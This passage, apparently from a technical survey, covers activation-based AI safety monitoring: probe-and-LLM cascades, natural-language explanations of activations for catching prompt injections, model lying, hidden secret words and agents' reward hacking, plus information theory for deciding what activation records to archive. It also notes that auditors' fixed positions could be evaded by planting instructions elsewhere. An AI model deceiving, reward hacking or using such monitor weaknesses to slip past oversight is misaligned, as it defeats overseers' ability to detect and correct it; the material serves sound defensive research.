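Kramár and colleagues use a more general rule with two thresholds. The monitor passes a prompt if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and flags it if the score reaches the upper one. Flash decides the cases in between. Their best cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, and sending more made the results worse. That cascade had a lower combined error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars overlap. A cascade costing about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt also beat Flash.

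McKenzie and colleagues instead send the larger model the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median, and average the two scores. With one fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters, this performed as well as running the model on every conversation, while running it on 40% of them. But their test sets were half high-stakes and half low-stakes, which puts the median near the boundary between the classes. If only one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, the median conversation would be obviously low-stakes, and the method would send the larger model the wrong conversations. Using two fixed thresholds avoids this problem.

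### Which activations are worth turning into text?

A probe outputs only a score. An NLA produces a description that a human reviewer can read, but it takes far more compute to run. The released verbalisers generate 130 tokens per activation on average. The table shows the compute needed for a 1,000-token conversation, assuming an 8-billion-parameter model that needs roughly 8 billion multiplications per generated token.

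| Method | Output | Multiplications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe on every token | 1,000 scores | 4 million |
| NLA on 5% of tokens | 50 explanations, 6,500 tokens | 52 trillion |
| NLA on every token | 1,000 explanations, 130,000 tokens | 1,040 trillion |

Even at 5%, the NLA writes about 4,900 words about a conversation of 750.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* tests which positions are worth explaining by explaining all of them, which produced 4.7 million descriptions. It covers the four open models with released NLAs and four sets of transcripts, in 14 combinations of model and dataset. Two of the sets contain prompt injections, which are instructions planted to hijack a model. Another contains lies told by two of the models, and the last comes from models trained to hide a secret word. A language model judged each description on its own,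 answering one question about the threat, such as whether the description indicated that the model was lying. The paper calls a description on-task if the answer was yes.

They then tested whether 13 signals could predict which positions would yield on-task descriptions. All 13 come from one ordinary run of the model over the text, before the NLA generates any descriptions. Several use attention heads, the parallel units within an attention step.

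| Signal | High when | Strongest signal in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surprisal | The model gave the actual token a low probability | 0 of 14 |
| Entropy | The model was unsure what comes next | 0 |
| Varentropy | Possible next tokens differ greatly in how surprising they would be | 0 |
| Temporal KL | The token changed the model's prediction | 0 |
| Lookback ratio | Attention goes to the supplied context | 0 |
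| Sink drain | Little attention goes to the first four tokens | 1 |
| Head disagreement | Heads in the same layer attend to different places | 2 |
| W | Sink drain is high and the lookback ratio is low | 0 |
| Residual jump | The final-layer activation differs greatly from the previous token's | 1 |
| Norm ratio | The activation vector is unusually long | 1 |
| Peak ratio | One number in the activation dwarfs the rest | 1 |
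| Dominant mass | A few habitually huge numbers make up most of the vector's length | 3 |
| Residual jump, NLA layer | The same jump in the activation the NLA reads, ignoring the habitually huge numbers | 5 |

None of the signals works very well. The median AUC was 0.584 and the highest was 0.796. The same signal can also point in opposite directions for different threats. At the useful positions, the model was usually sure of what came next in one of the injection datasets, but unsure when it was hiding a word. An auditor who guesses the direction wrong does worse than choosing at random.

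A much simpler method, a classifier trained only on chat structure, did better. Its inputs were whether a token belongs to the system message, a user message, the reply or the markers between them, and how far along it is. It doesn't require running the model, yet its AUC beat that of the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations. Combining signals in pairs helped, but the pairs still did worse than structure. With eight descriptions per transcript, and excluding the dataset where most positions were on-task anyway, 49% of the descriptions chosen by structure were on-task, against 39% for the best pairs and 19% for random choice.

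The main result is for a budget of 5% of positions. An audit succeeds if at least one description is on-task, and the percentages compare each method's success rate with the rate from explaining every position.

| Dataset | Structure | Random choice | Structure, if success takes three on-task descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenPromptInjection (planted instructions) | 99.5% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
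| Hidden secret words | 95.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| Tensor Trust (hijacking attempts) | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

On the fourth dataset, Liars' Bench, structure kept only 81.3%, because the evidence of lying is spread through the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are more reliable when they recur across descriptions, which is why the three-description column matters. The overhead of that extra safety is much more than 5%.

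The Tensor Trust result was almost guaranteed, since 68% to 86% of all its descriptions were on-task. Its models had instructions to protect an access code, and a model that obeyed them could satisfy the judge's question without any attack. The success rate therefore measures whether a relevant description turns up, but not how often the method would raise a false alarm.

These tests also unfairly favor chat structure, because each dataset puts its threat in a fixed part of the conversation and the classifier learned from labelled transcripts of the same kind. An attacker who knew which positions the auditor checks could put the instruction elsewhere. The transcripts were also short, with median lengths between 74 and 264 tokens, so 5% is roughly 4 to 13 descriptions. Longer agent transcripts remain untested.

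### Using one NLA on fine-tuned copies

Companies often fine-tune a model many times, and training a new NLA for each copy could cost more than the audit itself. To test whether a new NLA is necessary, the researchers ran each base model's NLA unchanged on the secret-word models, which are copies with a small set of added weights that make them hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow".

The descriptions often named the word, and a control shows that the NLA wasn't just guessing it from hints in the text. At positions where the text was identical for all three fine-tuned copies, descriptions of each copy's activations named that copy's word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. The difference must come from the activations. These copies differ only slightly from their base models, so the result gives little evidence about models with heavier retraining.

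The rules for choosing positions transferred less reliably. When the researchers selected a pair of signals on some models and applied it to a held-out model, the average AUC within transcripts was 0.80 for planted instructions but 0.47 for lying, no better than chance.

### Reading the monitor's own activations

An NLA can also describe a monitor model's activations. In *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs*, Bowkis and Africa used this to catch reward hacking, where agents cheat on their tasks.

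The first attempt used descriptions at eight evenly spaced points in each transcript. On one of three collections, a classifier that counts words in the descriptions caught cheating that the stated verdict missed. The classifier didn't help on the other two. Choosing points by the model's attention worked no better than spacing them evenly.

The description taken at the monitor's answer to a direct question about cheating did at least as well, and it beat the stated verdict on two of the three collections. So it can be worth adding a question that makes the model gather the relevant information at one position, instead of searching the transcript for such a position.

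Accuracy also depends on which model reads the descriptions. Without special training, a language model with half a billion parameters performed at about chance when reading the evenly spaced descriptions, and larger models did better. The word-counting classifier needs labelled examples, as does the more accurate probe. The case for the text is that it makes different mistakes. It sometimes caught cheating that a reader of the monitor's written reasoning missed.

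### Monitors in production

Anthropic also uses activations in production. Lindsey reports that some of the company's monitors are now based on tools that translate activations into text. He writes that the interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

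Monitors that read activations are becoming more urgent, partly because written reasoning is getting harder to monitor. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team at Anthropic doesn't yet consider its text-based tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

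## What must be kept when the later question is unknown?

Google's window probe can reduce a million-token prompt to one score because its builders knew what they were looking for. People who investigate an incident, however, have to work from a record made before they knew what to ask.

In the three-bit example, where a, b and c are independent, a code that stores only a is ideal if every question is about a, but useless to anyone who later asks for b. If any of the three bits might matter, the code has to keep all of them, so no compression is possible. If c is known never to matter, two bits are enough.

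Even a cleverer code can't save space without some assumption about the later questions. For example, storing whether a equals b and whether b equals c keeps two bits of information about X, but a, b and c are each still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

### What a general-purpose memory has to hold

In cybernetics, a regulator is anything that acts on a system to control the outcome, such as a thermostat. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it controls. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) objected that their proof shows only that the regulator's action is a deterministic function of the system's state. By that standard, a device that just copied the state to its output would count as a model. The proof also assumes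 that the regulator knows the state perfectly.

Wentworth's replacement, often called the Gooder Regulator theorem, is about what a regulator has to remember. Events happen in this order:

1. An observation X arrives, which gives evidence about S, the state of some system.
2. The regulator stores a summary M and loses X.
3. A question Q arrives. (Wentworth calls it Y, which here already means the relevant variable.)
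4. The regulator chooses a response R using only M and Q, and earns a payoff u(R,S,Q).

In the three-bit example, let S consist of two facts, b and the noisy copy of a that is wrong 10% of the time. The question asks for one of these facts, and a correct answer earns 1.

After observing x, the expected payoff of response r to question q is

Σₛ P(s|x)·u(r,s,q)

This formula depends on the observation x only through the posterior P(s|x), the probability of each possible state given x. Two observations with the same posterior therefore have the same best response to every question, so M can merge them. In the example, c doesn't affect the posterior, so the eight observations reduce to four groups, or 2 bits.

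To show that M can't be any shorter, Wentworth needs a condition on the questions. For any two different posteriors, there must be at least one question whose best response differs between them. If M merged two such observations, the regulator would have to give the same response to that question in both cases, and it would be wrong for at least one. So the smallest M that always allows the best response satisfies

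M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S|x) = P(S|x′)

This is the minimal sufficient statistic again, with the whole state S in place of a single relevant variable.

Two questions are enough to meet the condition in the example, because any two groups differ in a or in b. But a narrow set of questions can fail it. Suppose a monitor's observations put the probability of harm at either 60% or 90%, and the only later question is whether harm is more likely than not. The answer is yes at both probabilities, so M can merge the two cases. Suppose another question is whether to suspend the user's account, and suspending a harmless user is four times as bad as missing a harmful one. Suspension is then worthwhile only above 80%, so M has to distinguish 60% from 90%. If later questions can involve any relative weighting of these two errors, M has to keep the exact probability.

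We no longer have to list the questions, but we still have to decide what S includes. If S is a list of facts, a separate score for each fact may not be enough. For example, if two probes each return 50%, the two facts might always occur together or never occur together. The probability that both are true is 50% in the first case and zero in the second, and we can't tell which case holds from the two scores. If S is the activation itself, because someone might ask about any number in it, the posterior puts all its probability on that activation, and M has to keep everything.

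### Objections to the theorem

According to Wentworth, the result holds when the regulator makes optimal decisions, the information arrives in stages, storing it uses resources, and the later questions are varied enough. The proof also assumes, for simplicity, a single best policy.

A room thermostat is not a counterexample to Wentworth's version of the Good Regulator Theorem, because it stores nothing between readings and faces the same question every time, and so fails two of the theorem's conditions. A probe for cyberattack requests fails the same two. Readers have objected that good regulators often model nothing, and one commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a follow-up post from January 2025, gives the example of a thermostat, which keeps the temperature where the user set it without modelling or learning anything. The post's author answers that the theorem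 is a toy model, of interest for what it might reveal about agents.

The follow-up post also notes that the simpler versions of the theorem concern only behaviour. They show that a good regulator acts as if it had computed the posterior, but not that it actually did. Wentworth's memory version constrains the regulator's internals, but only by fixing which observations M distinguishes.

A commenter on Wentworth's post raised a more useful objection, that M alone doesn't contain the posterior. If noise flipped the copy of *a* 30% of the time instead of 10%, the best M would still be the same two bits, but a stored 1 would mean a 70% probability instead of 90%. The rest of the regulator has to convert the bits into probabilities. Similarly, archived SAE codes can't be interpreted without the dictionary.

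Another commenter worries about minimising M when the probabilities are only estimates, and suggests leaving some room for cases the estimates missed. The theorem doesn't specify how much. It also assumes the question is unrelated to the state, whereas an investigator's question usually arises from something that happened. This second gap is less serious, because as long as the question depends on X only through S, the regulator can treat it as further evidence and update the stored posterior.

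### When one record is better for every purpose

Suppose a company has to choose between two logs of the same events. David Blackwell worked out in the early 1950s when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. Let Fᵢ(x) be the probability that log F contains entry x when the true state is i, and define Gᵢ(y) in the same way for log G. G is a garbling of F if

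Gᵢ(y) = Σₓ Fᵢ(x)·K(x,y) for every state i

where K is a fixed table of probabilities that doesn't depend on the state. In other words, someone who has F could produce G by degrading it at random, without knowing the truth. Blackwell's theorem is that F is at least as good as G for every decision problem if and only if G is a garbling of F. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives several other equivalent criteria.

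One direction is easy, because anyone with F can garble it into G and then act as they would have with G. For the other direction, if no table K garbles F into G, one can construct a decision problem in which someone with G can expect to do better than someone with F.

In the three-bit example, storing a exactly is better for every purpose than storing a with 20% errors, because anyone can add the errors later. Storing a and storing b are not comparable. Each takes 1 bit, neither can be computed from the other, and each is better for some question.

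Counting bits of information can therefore mislead. In an example from *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026), an overseer monitors an AI agent that may be honest or may deviate from its instructions in one of two ways. Each log contains a red or a green signal, and the table shows how often the signal is red.

| | Honest | Deviation 1 | Deviation 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log F | 50% | 20% | 80% |
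| Log G | 50% | 40% | 73% |

If the three states are equally likely, F carries 0.185 bits of information about the state and G only 0.058. F is also better at telling any two states apart, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But G can be better when the overseer only has to decide whether to audit the agent. Suppose letting an honest agent continue earns 2, auditing a deviating one earns 1, and mistakes earn nothing. The overseer then earns 0.667 on average with F and 0.711 with G. F does worse because the two kinds of deviation together produce red signals 50% of the time, exactly as an honest agent does. Liu proves that F never becomes better than G for every decision, however many independent signals one collects from each log.

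Blackwell's theorem also assumes that people use information correctly. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) considers people who consistently distort the correct Bayesian probabilities. Within that class, Bayes' law is the only rule under which extra information never hurts and is always useful for some decision. A reader who misjudges evidence may therefore do worse with a fuller record. A fuller record is also more valuable to someone who steals it, because the theorem applies to their decisions too.

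### Assuming that the questions ignore certain changes

*Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Bloem-Reddy and colleagues, 2021) specifies what the later questions won't depend on instead of listing the questions. For example, a photo of a dog still shows a dog after a slight rotation. If none of the later questions depend on small rotations, the code can leave them out.

Formally, one declares some observations equivalent, and allows any question whose answer has the same probabilities for equivalent observations. The hardest such question is which group of equivalent observations X belongs to. Call its answer V(X). A code that answers this question perfectly loses nothing on any other allowed question. Dubois and colleagues measure the loss on a question as the increase in logarithmic loss from using the code instead of X. They prove that the lowest rate at which this loss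 stays below δ bits for every allowed question is

Rate(δ) = H(V(X)) − δ

or zero if δ is larger than H(V(X)).

If no later question depends on c in the three-bit example, V(X) is the pair (a, b), and the rate is 2 bits with no loss. Tolerating a loss of 1 bit saves 1 bit, for instance by storing only a, but the loss on a question about b is then the full 1 bit. Every bit saved adds one bit of loss on the worst question. The information bottleneck allowed a much better tradeoff because it had a single Y, so a code could leave a few errors in a with little loss.

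A correct assumption about what later questions will depend on can greatly reduce how much must be stored. A record of 1,000 fair coin flips takes 1,000 bits. If no later question depends on the order of the flips, the number of heads is enough, and its entropy is about 6 bits. But the number of heads usually isn't enough to tell whether there was a run of ten heads.

Nobody can compute V(X) for images, so Dubois and colleagues train a compressor using randomly altered images. One version has to reconstruct the original from an altered copy, and another has to recognise which altered copies come from the same original. On handwritten digits, the reconstructing version's rate fell from 185 bits to 79 and then to 5.7 as the alterations became stronger, though none of them changed which digit the image showed. The 5.7-bit rate came from replacing each image with another image of the same digit,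 and it is not far above the 3.3-bit minimum.

They also built a general-purpose image compressor from CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images to their captions. The "alteration" here is swapping an image for its caption, so they assumed that later questions would concern the kinds of things captions mention. They froze CLIP, trained a small compressor on its output, and tested the result on eight datasets not used in training, three of which are shown in the table.

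| Dataset | JPEG, bits per image | Code, bits per image | Accuracy using CLIP's full output | Accuracy using the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, photos of 1,000 kinds of object | 1,490,000 | 1,350 | 76.5% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR10, tiny photos | 10,500 | 1,410 | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| PCam, tissue slides | 96,000 | 1,490 | 84.5% | 80.9% |

The saving is 1,104-fold on ImageNet and sevenfold on CIFAR10. Nearly all of the difference comes from the size of the JPEG files, since the code is about the same length every time. The largest loss of accuracy was on the tissue slides, perhaps because captions on the web rarely describe cells in the detail a pathologist needs.

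Dubois and colleagues also conclude that their codes hold all the information needed for perfect accuracy on these datasets, because no two images with different labels received the same code. This test is weak because a random 1,000-bit fingerprint of each file would also pass it, yet no classifier could use the fingerprint to label a new image. The accuracy figures are better evidence because they measure information a classifier can use.

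They warn that the loss is permanent. If someone later needs to mark which pixels belong to which object, that may be impossible with the caption-based code. They suggest keeping one original and using the short code for the many duplicate copies.

A researcher looking for steganography would need to know which of several words with the same meaning a model chose, so we can't assume that later questions about activations will ignore that choice.

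### Betting that many questions share a summary

Instead of guessing what people will ignore, one can look for summaries that nearly everyone would want. To predict how one part of a gas will behave from measurements of another part, it helps to know the temperature, and the positions of individual molecules are useless. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a class of summaries that are useful in this way. A variable Λ is a natural latent of two observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

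- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. Each region of a gas in equilibrium has nearly the same temperature, and once that temperature is known, the details of one region give almost no further information about those of a distant one.

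Their main theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. If a fact can be recovered from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, they share it, and the mediator must contain everything they share. A natural latent meets both conditions, so every other mediator contains it, which makes it the smallest mediator.

A natural latent is the shortest summary of X₁ that can be used to answer any question about X₂ as well as X₁ itself could. Suppose X₁ consists of the bits a and b, and X₂ consists of a and c. The natural latent is a. Storing a preserves everything X₁ could contribute to any question about X₂, even if the question isn't known in advance, but b is lost, so questions about it can't be answered.

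Wentworth and Lorell are mainly interested in translation between minds. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different internal concepts, each satisfying mediation. Alice can be sure that her concept is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "only if" part holds because Bob's concept could be X₁ or X₂, so Alice's must be computable from either one.

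If the theorem's conditions hold only approximately, so does its conclusion. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and records whether each batch was mostly heads. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's result, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias can work out Carol's result with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

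Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either observation alone and the observations are independent given that quantity. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests searching datasets for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two, and computing what they share. The post's original proof contained an error, and a new proof followed in August 2026.

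Two people can also hold similar distributions and have entirely different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example with two observations, X₁ and X₂, of a million bits each. If X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, the natural latent is the whole million bits. If the two are independent, it is empty. Suppose one person is almost sure that X₂ is a copy but gives independence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and another is almost sure of independence but gives a copy that same probability. Their distributions differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only about 100 bits, but the first person would store a million bits and the second none. This is less of a concern than it may seem, because 100 bits is small only compared with a million, and they could find out who was right by looking at both observations once.

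*No Abstraction Without a Goal* argues that no summary suits everyone, because any summary reveals what its maker values by leaving out what mattered less. A military scout, for instance, reports the number of bombers in the enemy's hangar but not the bluejays. One commenter replies that the bombers do affect more of the future than the bluejays, because they influence who controls the land and which buildings survive. The post's author answers that caring about land and buildings is itself a goal. Another commenter points out that physical processes tend to preserve some information and destroy the rest. Two photographs of the same scene, for example, agree on the broad pattern of light but differ in the finest digits.

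The critics of goal-free summaries have the stronger case on safety records. Natural latents keep the information one part of the world carries about another, which is what most people usually want to know. But an investigator may want something local, such as an intention that a model represented at one token and then abandoned. If that intention left no trace in later activations or the output, the natural latent between them and the original activation would omit it.

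*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that learning systems may arrive at similar concepts because they face similar pressures, as sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors. On this view the similarity is real but can disappear when the architecture or the training changes. Codes designed around one model's concepts might then be hard to compare with the next model's codes.

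### Compressing without choosing

Random projection makes no attempt to decide what matters. It multiplies every activation by the same table of random numbers and keeps the k results. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that some such projection preserves the squared distance between every pair among n vectors to within a fraction ε, provided that

k ≥ 4·ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For a million activations, k is about 1,540 for a guaranteed error of at most 30% and about 11,800 for 10%. Qwen3-8B's activations have 4,096 numbers each, so the projection would shrink them by a factor of 2.7 at 30% but make them almost three times longer at 10%.

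The required k doesn't depend on the length of the original vectors, so the method would save much more on a model with very long activations. The required k also grows slowly with the number of vectors. A thousand times as many activations would need about 2,300 numbers each at 30%. The bound is a worst case, and real activations, which vary mostly along a limited number of directions, may need a smaller k.

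Random projection mainly preserves similarity between activations. After an incident, an investigator could take the activation at the moment of the bad decision and search the archive for others close to it. Reading off a specific property is harder. Projecting 4,096 numbers to 1,540 at random retains, on average, about 38% of the squared length of any given direction. SVD would keep the directions with high variance and drop the others completely, whereas random projection weakens all directions about equally. A faint warning sign may therefore be lost in the noise.

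A cruder option is to keep one bit per number. Jamil's *Binarized activations for post-hoc interpretability and representation analysis in deep neural networks* records only whether each unit in a ReLU layer is active, which makes the data 60 times smaller. A method built on these bits highlighted the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision about as well as established gradient-based methods. On one network it beat another method by 8% on one measure and 2% on another, and ran more than a hundred times faster. These results, mostly from image classifiers, are good for a purpose known in advance, but they don't show that on-off patterns would be enough to answer a question nobody had thought of.

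### Keeping the activations or keeping the codes

The table compares the options for one layer of Qwen3-8B. The SAE row assumes a dictionary of 65,536 entries, 65 of them active, with 7 bits per score. The NLA row assumes 130 tokens per description at 3 bits each.

| What one keeps | Size per million tokens | What one can ask later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text, as token numbers | 8 MB | Anything, if the text is genuine and the model is still available |
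| Raw activations | 8.2 GB | Anything about that layer |
| Random projection to 1,540 numbers | 3.1 GB | Which activations resemble each other |
| Activations rounded to 4 bits per number | 2.3 GB | Anything that doesn't depend on fine detail |
| SAE codes | 0.19 GB | Concepts that have an entry |
| NLA descriptions | 0.05 GB | Whatever the descriptions mention, including false claims |
| Twenty probe scores | 0.04 GB | The twenty chosen properties |

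By Blackwell's theorem, raw activations are at least as good as any code computed from them, because one can always compute the code later but can't recover the exact activations from a lossy code. This matters most when the tools are improving. For example, someone who had saved only SAE codes from the model in the hidden-motive audit could not have run an NLA on its activations a year later.

Keeping everything, however, takes a lot of storage. A service that handles a billion tokens a day would produce 8.2 TB of activations daily at one layer and 295 TB at all 36. Keeping only one layer could leave out what a later question needs, since an NLA at a different layer did not reveal the motive in the same audit.

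A reasonable compromise is to keep the text permanently and the raw activations for about a month, and after that to keep only their codes, except for flagged conversations and a random 1% of the rest. For the billion-token service, a month of raw activations at one layer takes about 246 TB, and the random sample adds 82 GB a day. The random sample is important because the flags come from probes that detect targets chosen in advance. If an incident in an unflagged conversation came to light after two months, investigators would probably have only the text and codes.

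The text is most worth protecting, because anyone with the model's weights can recompute the rest from it. The altered transcripts in the Hugging Face incident show how recomputation can fail. If the server that runs the model logs the exact tokens it processes somewhere the agents can't write, the activations can still be recovered after a transcript is altered, provided the company has kept the old weights and gives investigators access to them.

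## What goes wrong when the model and the compressor are learned?

A trained network adds no randomness, so anyone with the text and the weights can recompute its activations. That helps investigators, but it makes I(X;T), the bottleneck's measure of rate, harder to use. In the three-bit example, the codes lost information by flipping bits at random, and we knew all the probabilities. Here we have no random flips, and nobody knows the probabilities of real text.

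### Measuring information in a network without noise

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, explain the problem with a single hidden neuron. It multiplies a normally distributed input X by a weight w and applies tanh, a function that squashes any number into the range between −1 and 1:

h = tanh(w·X)

For any w except 0, different inputs give different outputs, so h determines X. If X is continuous, specifying it exactly takes infinitely many bits, so I(X;h) is infinite. If X has only finitely many values, I(X;h) equals the entropy H(X). Training can't change I(X;h) in either case.

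To get a number that moves, researchers sort the outputs into bins and calculate the information from the bin alone. These are the results for an input with variance 1 and 30 equal bins between −1 and 1:

| Weight w | True I(X;h) | Information from the bin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | infinite | 2.64 bits |
| 1 | infinite | 4.88 bits |
| 10 | infinite | 2.04 bits |
| 100 | infinite | 1.15 bits |

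If training gradually increases the weight, the binned estimate rises and then falls. It falls because a large weight makes tanh push nearly every output close to −1 or 1, so most outputs land in the two end bins. This looks like compression, but h determines X as exactly at the end of training as at the start.

### Does deep learning work by compressing?

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, used bins like these to argue that the bottleneck explains deep learning. They trained small tanh networks to give a yes-or-no label to each of 4,096 input patterns, and tracked how much information each layer held about the input and the label. The layers gained information about the label in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. After training, the layers were on or near the bottleneck's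 curve of best possible tradeoffs between keeping information about the label and discarding information about the input.

They attributed the second phase to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which computes each update from a small random sample of the data. They also believed that this compression largely explains why deep networks do well on new data instead of overfitting, or just memorising their training examples.

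Saxe and colleagues reproduced the two phases with the original code, but when they replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit, the network's information about the input only rose. They also found that some networks did well on new data without compressing, while others compressed but didn't do well. Tanh networks compressed even when every update used the whole dataset, so random sampling of the training data wasn't the cause. In one experiment where some of the inputs were irrelevant, the network did lose information about those inputs, but while it was learning the task rather than in a later phase.

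*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) found that the bins had been measuring how tightly the network clusters inputs that share a label, not a loss of information. In the 4,096-pattern network, each layer's true information about the input is 12 bits throughout training, for all but a negligible set of weights. As the bins get smaller, the measured curves flatten out at that value. With larger bins, the curves show the clustering.

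Goldfeld and colleagues then added a little random noise to every hidden neuron, which makes the true information finite and able to change. In an image classifier, a small amount of noise left the average number of errors at 50. Some noisy networks compressed, and the information always followed the clustering. But a version with restricted weights, which hardly compressed, had a test accuracy of 98%, compared with 97% for the version that compressed. They concluded that compression and good performance on new data may not be causally related.

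They also corrected Saxe and colleagues on one point by constructing a network that compresses without a squashing function like tanh. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) reached the same conclusion using bins that adapt to the activations. In its experiments, the amount of compression varied a lot with the random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better performance on new data.

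The critics were right about the measurement. The remaining claim, that trained networks often group inputs that need the same answer, is much weaker than the claim that they discard everything else. Other researchers instead study how much information the trained weights contain about the training data. Zaidi and colleagues report that this quantity puts an upper limit on the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data.

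*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) revived the theory for language models. It reports that OLMo2 7B, an open model, first gains information about its inputs during training and then slowly compresses. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters struggled to compress. Across six families of models, those measured as better compressed also did better on benchmarks.

Their method measures how closely each activation points toward a set of random directions, converts the results into soft assignments, and computes the entropy of the average. This is a smooth form of binning, with a temperature in place of the bin size, and it tracks how spread out the activations are much as the older bins did. In most of the results, X is a single token rather than the whole preceding text, because most long passages occur only once in the data.

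The score for good compression is the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), with 1 as the ideal. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that this ideal is looser than the true bottleneck limit. In the three-bit example, no code could score above 0.64, so a low score can come from noise in Y rather than a wasteful code. The correlation with benchmarks may still be useful, but it doesn't show that language models discard information they don't need.

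The structure of a transformer gives a reason to doubt that they do. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that each step adds its result to the existing vector, which tends to preserve earlier information. Even late layers hold a lot of information that isn't needed to predict the next word.

### Activations that determine the prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token, so that one vector determines the entire prompt.

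The proof treats the difference between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. Because a transformer consists of very smooth operations, this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random choice has probability zero of hitting. For any two prompts, one can construct weights that give them different activations, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore separate the prompts with probability one, and this remains true after training because gradient descent can't compress a spread-out range of starting weights into a probability-zero set. The result assumes smooth activation functions, which rules out plain ReLU. Someone could still deliberately choose weights that give two prompts the same activations, for example by giving two tokens the same input vector.

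Nikolaou and colleagues then compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found no collisions, which they defined as pairs less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

They also recovered prompts from activations. An activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so their algorithm finds the first token by trying candidates until one reproduces the first activation. It then keeps that token and finds the second the same way. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most about a million tries. The algorithm recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average when gradients guided the search and 65 minutes when it tried tokens at random. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the algorithm didn't depend on the text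 being predictable.

The experiment used the activations at every position. By the theorem, the activation at the last position is enough to determine the input, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the input from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the general problem as having one correct answer that is difficult to compute. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem to the model's probabilities for the next token.

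The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round them. One stored activation of Qwen3-8B has 65,536 bits, and specifying an arbitrary token from the model's vocabulary takes about 17.2 bits. There are therefore more possible 3,900-token prompts than possible stored activations, so some of these prompts must produce the same stored activation. Ordinary prose takes only about 3 bits per token, so one activation could hold at most about 22,000 tokens of it, far fewer than a million-token codebase contains.

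An archive of activations is therefore also an archive of users' messages, and a company that deletes a conversation's text but keeps its activations still has nearly all of the conversation's content. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that companies should protect activations and text equally.

The theorem makes mutual information almost useless for comparing layers because, apart from rounding, the activations at every layer hold all the information in the prompt, both before and after training. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails on a raw activation, missing information is not the cause.

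### How many samples an estimate needs

Lossy codes and noisy networks do have a finite mutual information that varies, but someone has to estimate it. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on any method that gives a guaranteed lower bound. Suppose that, whatever the true distribution, the method's answer is below the true value at least 99% of the time. Then from N samples, with probability at least 96%, its answer is at most

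2·ln N + 5

in natural-log units. That is 47 bits for a million samples and 67 bits for a billion. A 100-token passage of English carries about 300 bits, and certifying that a code preserves all of it would take around 10⁴⁴ samples.

You can't tell from samples how many rare possibilities there are. Suppose a thousand uniform random draws from some range are all different. If the range holds a billion values, the entropy is about 30 bits, and if it holds a billion billion, the entropy is about 60 bits. A thousand draws will almost certainly show no repeats in either case, so a guaranteed lower bound based on them can't exceed 30 bits, even if the true entropy is 60.

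*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit in terms of sample size, which must grow exponentially with the information. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in an earlier proof that a popular neural estimator needed far fewer samples. They suggest training one predictor for X alone and another for X given Y, then subtracting the second predictor's loss from the first's. This gave realistic values in their tests, but the estimate can be too high or too low.

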